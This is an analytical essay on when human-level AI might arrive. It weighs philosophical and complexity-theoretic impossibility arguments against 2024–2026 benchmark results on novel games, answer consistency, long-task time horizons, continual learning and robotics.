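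Alpcan and colleagues argued in 2017 that AGI research had not really begun, because nobody could define the goal mathematically or explain how the brain works. They thought steady improvement of existing methods would not help until somebody did. Nobody has done either, yet AI has improved enormously since. They also listed computer vision and language understanding among the problems called AI-complete, meaning as hard as AI as a whole. Machines now do a great deal of both, so either these problems were easier than AI as a whole or much of the whole problem has been solved.

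### The frame problem and common sense

The frame problem is a precise example of what rules leave out. Suppose a robot carries a cup to the kitchen. Its rules imply that the cup is now in the kitchen, but they don't imply that the walls are still the same colour unless another rule states that carrying cups doesn't change it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians eventually found compact ways to express these statements, so the narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

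The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires picking out what is relevant, and that doing so is in general intractable, meaning that the computation required soon exceeds what any possible computer could do. When people learn something new, they usually know which of their other beliefs to reconsider, although almost any belief could turn out to matter. A computer that checked every combination of just fifty beliefs would have to check about $10^{15}$ of them.

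Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the mathematical limit each one relies on. He treats Fodor's as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable, because Fodor did not claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly. This weakens the argument a lot, since people often overlook relevant facts and a human-level machine only has to do about as well. To produce each word, a language model uses weights adjusted in training to calculate how much every earlier word should count, rather than searching through combinations. This is a quick approximation that sometimes fails, but the brain presumably uses a quick approximation too.

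Common sense poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. It includes a vast number of everyday facts and the ability to use them in new situations. Mitchell thinks machines would need the basic grasp infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other people, as well as the ability to form abstractions and see analogies. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to capture this in a machine.

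Earlier researchers tried to write common sense down as logical statements. Text turned out to be a better source, because writers constantly rely on common sense even when they never state it. In stories, a dropped wine glass tends to break, and a model has to reflect that to predict the next word well. It is less certain whether the model could apply the same knowledge to a scene that nobody has described, though Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games is encouraging. Either way, common sense no longer looks like a single obstacle that blocks all further progress.

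### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell's paper describes four mistaken assumptions that make researchers expect human-level AI too soon. One is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is a more general form of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3, each of which was described as a step towards something much bigger.

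Deep Blue fits the description well, since improving a chess program doesn't make it better at anything else. GPT-3 fits it badly, because training it to continue text also made it able to translate, summarise and answer questions, and its successors write software. Progress on one ability that brings progress on others, without separate work for each, is some evidence of a continuum between them. Language models have shown this for many tasks involving text and code, but that isn't evidence that the continuum extends to everything people do.

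Another mistake is to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that sight and movement are extremely sophisticated skills because animals have been evolving them for hundreds of millions of years, but that people don't notice how much they involve because they use them without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are not very good at it, and a machine doesn't need to do much to match them.

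Even experts have overlooked the paradox. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what goes on in that second. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, found the asymmetry "surprisingly resilient" more than thirty years after Moravec described it.

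However, it has held less well for perception than for movement. Machines learned to recognise faces and objects once researchers had millions of labelled photographs, but their movements improved much more slowly. This suggests that the amount of recorded practice matters at least as much as a skill's age. People have written down a great deal of reasoning and taken billions of photographs, but they have hardly recorded what their muscles do when they tie a shoelace. If missing data is the main obstacle, researchers could overcome it much faster than if the difficulty lay in reproducing what evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

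Mitchell next criticizes what the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976 called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the claim was still convincing. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. When machines beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were better readers, but some systems had only found statistical shortcuts to the right answers. This is a good reason to distrust a score whose meaning comes mostly from the name of the test, but not to distrust results that anyone can check without relying on a name, such as a working program or a proof that Lean accepts.

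The last of the four fallacies is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on the body. The brain systems for thinking are closely connected to those for sensing and moving, and everyday language is full of physical metaphors for abstract ideas. Emotions and social life also seem to be part of intelligence. In a March 2021 talk, Mitchell turned this point into a fifth fallacy, the belief that intelligence exists in a pure form, separate from any particular creature's goals and limitations. Curiosity and a tendency to imitate others, for example, may be requirements for general intelligence rather than human quirks.

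All of this evidence concerns how people think, and there may be other ways to think. Alpcan and colleagues, who also emphasise embodiment, point out that planes and birds fly differently although the same aerodynamics applies to both. Language models learned a great deal without bodies, though from text by people who had them. Mitchell concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from emotion, selfhood and the rest.

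Together, the fallacies are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon. They give much less support to predictions that it will arrive late, because refuting bad arguments for optimism doesn't show how much work is left.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in two later books, argued that mathematics proves the mind is not a computer. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) still includes this argument among the main objections to computational theories of mind.

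The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let $F$ be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply mechanically, and suppose it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there is a true sentence $G_F$ that $F$ cannot prove. From this Lucas reasoned:

1. Any machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system $F$.
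2. If $F$ is consistent, the machine can never prove $G_F$.
3. A human mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true.
4. So no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

The standard reply concerns the third step. What the mathematician can actually prove is a conditional,

$$\text{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F,$$

where $\text{Con}(F)$ is the statement that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ can prove this conditional as well. The mathematician gets further only by knowing that $F$ is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind. Logicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in its axioms. People may well be inconsistent themselves, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

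As Guerzhoy reads Penrose, human thought may be a computational process in some sense, but one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not carry out. Engineers who understood the physics of that process might then build another kind of machine that used it.

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would matter little for human-level AI as forecasters define it, because no occupation requires anyone to judge the Gödel sentence of their own mind. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine subject to Gödel's limit can still solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years, but it doesn't refute Lucas, since a formal system can prove that theorem.

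### The mathematics of complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached a second edition in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the first edition's reasoning step by step. In shortened form:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and this takes a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
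3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system that well.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, roughly, a system whose behaviour depends on a long history and which cannot be described by averages without losing essential information. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simpler examples. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the third premise. They claim the kind of impossibility that mathematicians have proved for the halting problem, where no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. But they mostly show that no *known* kind of mathematics can model complex systems. They rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that none ever will. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could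 not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

The second premise is weaker still. Suppose that errors in a model of the brain double every second. An error of one part in a million would then be as large as the signal itself after twenty seconds, since $2^{20}$ is about a million, and nobody could use the model to predict what a particular person will say. Weather forecasts have the same problem over a couple of weeks, yet a weather program can easily produce a realistic year of weather that never happened. Human-level AI similarly has to behave as some competent person might, without matching any real one. Rapaport draws the distinction more generally, between emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings in detail, and simulation, which only has to produce the right results. Simulation is enough for most AI researchers.

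Landgrebe and Smith also thought that mastery of language was both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data a neural network would need to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Developers have since collected that data, and language models now hold long conversations about almost anything. They can handle replies that depend on what was said much earlier because they take thousands of previous words into account. The models still make mistakes, and Landgrebe and Smith expect any imperfect model to fail at the wrong moment, for instance by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. But people also act on incomplete models of the world and misunderstand one another, so occasional failures don't put a machine below human level.

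### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most rigorous-looking argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas, they accept that human thought may be a form of computation. But they claim to prove that training a system on data to think like a human is impossible in practice, because it would take an astronomical amount of computation.

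Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. This proof establishes NP-hardness, which means that the problem is not tractable unless P = NP. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

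The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as $n$ binary digits, with something a person might do in it. For every situation there is a set $B_s$ of human-like behaviours, out of a larger set $B$ of possible ones. Let $h(A)$ be the probability that a program $A$ does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

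$$h(A) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a random choice would look human. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that chance is 1%, and the program only has to beat it by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Her data contain no errors, she may use any existing or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They reason that if it is intractable under such generous conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

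To show that it is intractable, they use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of yes-or-no questions with answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The rest of the proof goes like this:

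1. Suppose that a fast learning method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its questions as situations and its answers as behaviours, and give the examples to $M$.
3. Run $M$ many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, $M$ will very probably have found one that beats the coin toss. If no program can beat the coin toss, then nothing $M$ produced will.
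5. The test scores therefore reveal which case is true, and the whole procedure is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, $M$ cannot exist.

Step 3 requires little testing. If $M$ beats chance by five percentage points, about 3,700 fresh examples are enough to tell a given program from a coin toss with 99% confidence.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it such as language. They call impressive systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, van Rooij goes further and calls human-level AGI "impossible", saying there will never be enough computing power to create it by machine learning.

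### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes between the description of the problem, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Dr Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to an arbitrary puzzle that may have nothing to do with people. There is no reason to expect the method to work on that puzzle, so the contradiction does not follow.

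The proof works if $M$ has to learn every such distribution. But then it shows only that some patterns, such as the output of a good encryption program, are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. The proof does not depend on $\mathcal{D}$ being about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would prove that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in the ImageNet image collection, though machines learned to do so in 2012. The same substitution would also prove that learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable, when it is trivial.

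A problem can be easy even if it belongs to a class that is hard in general. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on another list holds. It is NP-hard in general, but easy if no condition mentions more than two variables. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A method that suits this structure could learn human behaviour even if it failed on nearly everything else.

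Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. One candidate is encryption, which people can carry out with pen and paper. A machine could not learn to predict the messages someone encrypts with a secret key, but neither could another person, so human-level AI should not be required to do it. Learning also becomes much easier if the examples include the person's intermediate steps. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. The reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the proof, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it in print.

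The proof requires a system to do only slightly better than chance, and Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to do even that. But language models often correctly predict the next word piece in human writing, which a random guess among tens of thousands of possible pieces would almost never do. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this advantage will disappear as situations get more complicated. That is possible, but so far models have got better at long and complicated texts.

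Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, perhaps on one planet among very many. But there is a third possibility, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger without limit, and human beings are a single case of a fixed size. Evolution could have solved that case without a fast method for all the others, and engineers could do the same.

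### Impossible, impossible by this method, or slow

These arguments are often quoted together as reasons why human-level AI is far away, but they have very different effects on a forecast. An argument that human-level AI is impossible doesn't support any date. It lowers the highest probability that a forecast can ever reach. If $q$ is the chance that the argument is right, and $G(t)$ is the probability of arrival by year $t$ if it is wrong, then

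$$F(t) = (1 - q)\,G(t).$$

If the impossibility arguments are wrong, assume the survey's forecast for HLMI holds, with a 50% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Someone who gives Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith together a 20% chance of being right then reaches even odds of HLMI only when the survey's figure reaches 62.5%, which is in the early 2070s if the curve is roughly straight between those points. At 50% or more, they never reach even odds. Given how well the replies to these arguments work, 20% is probably far too high, and a 2% chance would put even odds only a couple of years after 2047.

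An argument that one *method* cannot work leaves the date depending on when someone finds a better one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks have severe limits. Such a network answers yes when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are inputs of 0 or 1. It cannot answer yes when exactly one input is 1 and no otherwise. That would require

$$w_1 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad b \le 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

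The two conditions with ">" add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and the other two add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, so no choice of weights works. The proof is correct, and it helped turn researchers away from neural networks. But a network with one more layer can do the task easily, and within about two decades researchers had good ways to train such networks. Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules has also held up, but it did not rule out machines that learn. Even a repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would cover only machines that learn from samples of human behaviour. Reinforcement learning on proofs and programs already goes beyond that, because it scores an answer by whether it works, not by whether a person would have given it.

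A theoretical argument supports a date for human-level AI only if it shows that progress will be *slow* and is combined with an estimate of the speed. The intractability proof doesn't provide that estimate, although van Rooij and colleagues mention the next few decades, because NP-hardness doesn't determine how large a problem has to be before solving it becomes impractical. Suppose the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every eight years. After a century, the same money would buy about $2^{41}$ times as much computing. If the computation needed for learning grows as $2^n$, where $n$ is the length of a situation in binary digits, that increase would allow situations only 41 digits longer, and human-level AI might take many thousands of years. If it grows as $2^{n/1000}$, the same increase would allow 41,000 more digits, or several pages of text. The proof is compatible with both rates,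 since both are exponential.

Moravec's paradox and the difficulty of common sense are better grounds for expecting slow progress, because they concern specific abilities that researchers can observe. But they don't establish how fast progress will be either. Moravec described the paradox in the same year as the failed forecast of human-level AI by 2010.

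## What tests show current AI systems cannot yet do

Sceptics who think human-level AI is far off usually say that AI can't learn something new from a little experience, get easy things right every time, finish long tasks, keep learning after training ends, or handle physical objects. Researchers have tests for most of these abilities, and some of the claims have stopped being true since 2024. Repeated results on the same test show how fast an ability is improving, but a test can't show how long AI will take to gain an ability it lacks.

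### Learning an unfamiliar game

In October 2025, Marcus (2025) declared "Game over" for the hope that language models would soon lead to AGI. One reason was that they still couldn't handle problems unlike those in their training data, a weakness of neural networks he had been writing about for nearly thirty years.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system copes with problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles helps only a little. Language models did very badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder, and in spring 2026 ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with simple two-dimensional games.

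The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of games without instructions. A player has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience, and found that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so a system that finds the answer only after thousands of random moves earns little. At first, the leading models could hardly play. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

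GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. A harness is the program that shows the model each new state of the game, carries out the model's chosen move, and controls how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested, the standard harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, without the plans that had led to its earlier moves.

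OpenAI made two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarised the history when it grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's "provider adapter" does the same for Astra. Neither change gives a model any information about the games.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | held back from the public | 0.43% | |
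| GPT-5.6 Sol | held back from the public | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | held back from the public | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise in a few months. After the launch, many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

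The higher score is probably the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a new game, since a person taking the test would keep their thoughts from one move to the next. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness, where the model has to write down whatever it will need later. Astra takes these notes imperfectly. It scored 35.2% in that harness with its private reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, perhaps because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness kept.

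ARC Prize had expected machines to still need much more trial and error than people, even in games they could solve. But with the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who finished the level. It wrote its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the steps of a plan, and it rarely wasted moves once it understood a game. People remain far cheaper to run. A player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of nine games, while Astra's cheapest run with the adapter cost $17,332, though that price covers much more than electricity.

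When the games came out, Chollet guessed that a leading model would master them in about a year, but it took six months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also accepted that Astra looked like a real advance. He felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's shorthand is one. He was only partly vindicated, because he had also argued that language models were the wrong way to reach AGI, and Astra is descended from them. But OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so outsiders can't tell how much of its design is new.

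Marcus thinks the key question now is how robust the ability is. He expects AI to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. One of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, reproduced in gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, would be a natural next test. It requires AI to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this, but its games have fixed rules and wait for the player to move, while a commercial game may demand quick reactions in a three-dimensional world. AI can now learn from little experience, at least on small, self-contained problems.

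### Getting easy things right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer easy questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions are in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

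Each model answered every question six times. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is $\binom{c_j}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. The strict score for a group multiplies these chances:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

The scoring is so strict that a model that answers 23 of the 24 questions in a group correctly scores $\frac{5}{15}$, or one third. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%.

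If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time, since $0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$. The best models do much better than that because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its results rarely change between tries, but it gets about 2% of the questions wrong every time. A user can often catch a random error by asking again, but not one the model repeats every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half the shortfall to random errors and half to repeated ones.

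People also make mistakes on this test, getting 90.8% of the final questions right on a single try without a calculator or the internet. They did not have to answer sixteen times, but a person's chance of getting all sixteen right can't be higher than the chance of getting one right. If the four versions are equally hard, the average person would score no more than 90.8% on the strict measure, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra. The selection of questions even favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues dropped any group whose original question was solved by fewer than three of four people, and kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong.

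So the test shows that people and the best models fail at different things, not that people are more reliable overall. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because they misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More reasoning barely helped with this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Reasoning probably can't supply details that the model missed in the image.

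Reliability is improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed the strict test on 16.6% of groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, failed on 7.6% (each figure has a margin of error of four to six points). Text questions that rely on common sense are also becoming less of a weak spot. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles. Its makers used to advertise that ordinary people outperformed every model on it, but they have now crossed out that claim, though their human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

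In November, Marcus (2026) still listed poor reliability among the reasons companies were getting little return on AI, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He acknowledged an argument that things are improving, but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This claim is about investors' patience and could be right even if human-level AI arrives in ten years.

### Finishing long tasks

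Small errors add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time, so it has to notice and repair its own mistakes. METR's time horizon measures how well agents do this.

METR first pays skilled people to do a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. The people have about five years' experience on average. Agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve for how their success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

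$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $k$ is how steeply success falls off. This $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80%. Neither is the time that the agent itself takes, which is usually several times less than a person's.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

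On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, double what had been the best result less than three weeks earlier. METR warned the same day that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. The May figures predate GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

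If the trend continues, one can estimate when agents will manage a month's work, about 167 hours. From 3.1 hours this takes

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{3.1} \approx 5.75$$

doublings. METR's original estimate was one doubling every seven months, which gives 40 months, or September 2029. At four months per doubling the wait is 23 months, until April 2028. Even that is slightly slower than the recent pace in *METR Time Horizons*, a tenfold increase per year, although the post expects progress to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. For the same point to be twenty years away, each doubling would have to take three and a half years, six times as long as METR's original estimate.

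An 80% success rate is too low for most jobs, however. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, they are growing too, but from a much lower starting point.

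Software tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. The agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and might take someone who knows the project well much less.

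METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon were a thousand times shorter than software's, it would be about eleven seconds instead of 3.1 hours. Reaching a month would then take nearly sixteen doublings, ten more than in software, or about five to nine years at four to seven months per doubling. METR found similar growth in the other fields it examined, but those fields all had tests. A wait of several decades would require much slower growth in fields without tests, which is possible where there are few scored attempts.

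### Learning on the job

A new employee often becomes much more useful over the first year. Current AI systems mostly don't improve in this way, because developers fix a model's weights before releasing it. With continual learning, a model would keep changing as it worked, so that what it learned one day would shape how it thought the next. Sceptics regard the lack of continual learning as one of the main obstacles to human-level AI, and some argue that a system with fixed weights has only a large collection of frozen skills.

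It is easy to keep training a model on new examples, but hard to do so without damaging what it already knows. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces error on the new examples, and the same weights also store older skills. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind proposed adding a penalty, so that training minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

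Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, $w_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ measures how much the old skills depend on that weight. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old skills. The method slows forgetting, but with each new skill fewer weights are free to change.

Developers have mostly worked around the problem by relying on the agent's working text and notes. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% in one ARC-AGI-3 harness and 99.9% in the other, which let it keep its reasoning. The argument about frozen skills is therefore overstated, because a model with fixed weights learned the rules of games it had never seen faster than most people did.

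People spend only about ten minutes on each of those games, though, and a job lasts years. Someone who listened to speech for a working month would hear about 1.5 million words. OpenAI's version of the ARC-AGI-3 harness gave the model room for 175,000 tokens, or word pieces, which is less than a tenth of that. The agent has to keep the rest in summaries or searchable files. People also forget most of what they hear, but notes are a poor substitute for practice, which changes people in ways they couldn't write down. Doctors, for example, get better with practice at telling which patients are seriously ill.

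No 2026 result shows a released model building up skill over months in one workplace. Developers release new versions every few months and can train each one on the last one's mistakes, so AI as a whole keeps improving even though each model stops learning once it is released. This does little for a firm if the developer never learns how that firm works. How much this limit delays human-level AI depends on whether longer memory and better notes are enough for most jobs. They have done more than sceptics expected so far, and a better method of updating weights could come from a single good idea. That makes the date hard to predict, but it isn't a reason to expect a wait of decades.

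### Handling the physical world

In July 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, repeated his long-standing case for scepticism, using household robots and driverless cars as examples. A teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks, but no machine learns either skill so quickly. LeCun concludes that language models do not understand the physical world and that machines will have to learn to understand it by watching and acting. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

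The comparison with the teenager is partly unfair, because those twenty hours come after sixteen or seventeen years of seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, since he argues that children use those years to learn how the world behaves, and that machines don't yet have a good way to do the same. However, the example combines two claims. The first, that machines can't drive, is no longer true in the cities where Waymo runs its taxis. The second, that machines can't *learn* to drive as efficiently as a person, still holds, as Waymo needed many years and an enormous amount of driving data. Learning efficiency matters for Chollet's definition of AGI, but the surveys' definition of HLMI requires only that the machine can do the work.

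Household robots are further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which earlier robots could hardly do. It was slow and sometimes failed. Moravec's paradox has therefore weakened a little for movement too, but a robot that can tidy up in a demonstration is still a long way from one that a family can leave unsupervised, since a robot that handles 200 objects a day and drops 1% of them would drop two a day.

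The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are a particular problem for robots. Models repeatedly failed when objects were partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring, and kitchens are full of such objects. The best model got 90% on the strict score for spatial questions, but Claude Fable 5.2 got only 74%. Robots also have less time to think. Astra had no time limit for each move in ARC-AGI-3, but a robot has to catch a slipping glass at once.

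Lack of data may be the main reason robots lag behind, and a company with enough money could collect more. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would record 36.5 million hours in a year, more than two thousand times as much. But few customers will buy robots in those numbers before they are useful, and the robots won't become useful without the practice. Driverless cars got past this problem because investors covered years of losses. If robots follow the same path, useful ones seem more likely to take ten or fifteen years than two or three, and they could take several decades if controlling hands turns out to be much harder than steering a car.

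### Which gaps could take decades

Since 2024, AI systems have become mostly able to do two things sceptics cited as beyond them, learning the rules of small unfamiliar games and answering written questions that need common sense. Reliability and performance on long software tasks have improved so quickly that anyone forecasting several decades to human-level AI needs to explain why the improvement would slow sharply. Developers have partly worked around the lack of continual learning but haven't solved it. Physical skill is the only gap on the list that could plausibly last for decades by itself, and it doesn't count under the expert panel's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work.

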